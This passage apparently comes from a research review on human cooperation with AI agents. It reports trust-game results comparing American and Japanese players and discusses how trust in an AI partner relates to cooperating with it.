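The clearest laboratory evidence comes from games in which the person knows that the machine has already cooperated. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) reports a trust game in which the second player can split the proceeds so that each gets 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In the United States, 75% of second players shared with a person and 34% with an AI. In Japan the figures were 66% and 56%, and the difference was not significant. Americans who had exploited an AI rated their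 guilt at 0.7 out of 6 on average, compared with 2.5 among the Japanese.

The usual assumption is that players are self-interested, and a self-interested player would take the 100 points from anybody. People who share depart from this assumption, and Americans came closer to it when their partner was a machine.

The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reports that studies have repeatedly found people cooperate less with machines than with other people. According to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), this effect is clearest in one-shot games without communication. It may be weaker in teams, whose members usually interact more than once and can talk.

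Li and Lee's approach relies on a link between trusting an AI partner and cooperating with it, but people who exploit an AI trust it to cooperate without cooperating themselves. Of the American second players who expected the AI to cooperate, only 35% cooperated in return. The prediction that an uncooperative AI loses trust can still hold, even though people may not cooperate with an AI they trust.

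Partial adaptation predicts that disagreement ends once people know what the robot can do. But in the hallway experiment by Nikolaidis and colleagues, what people had learned about the robot gave them a reason to keep disagreeing with it.
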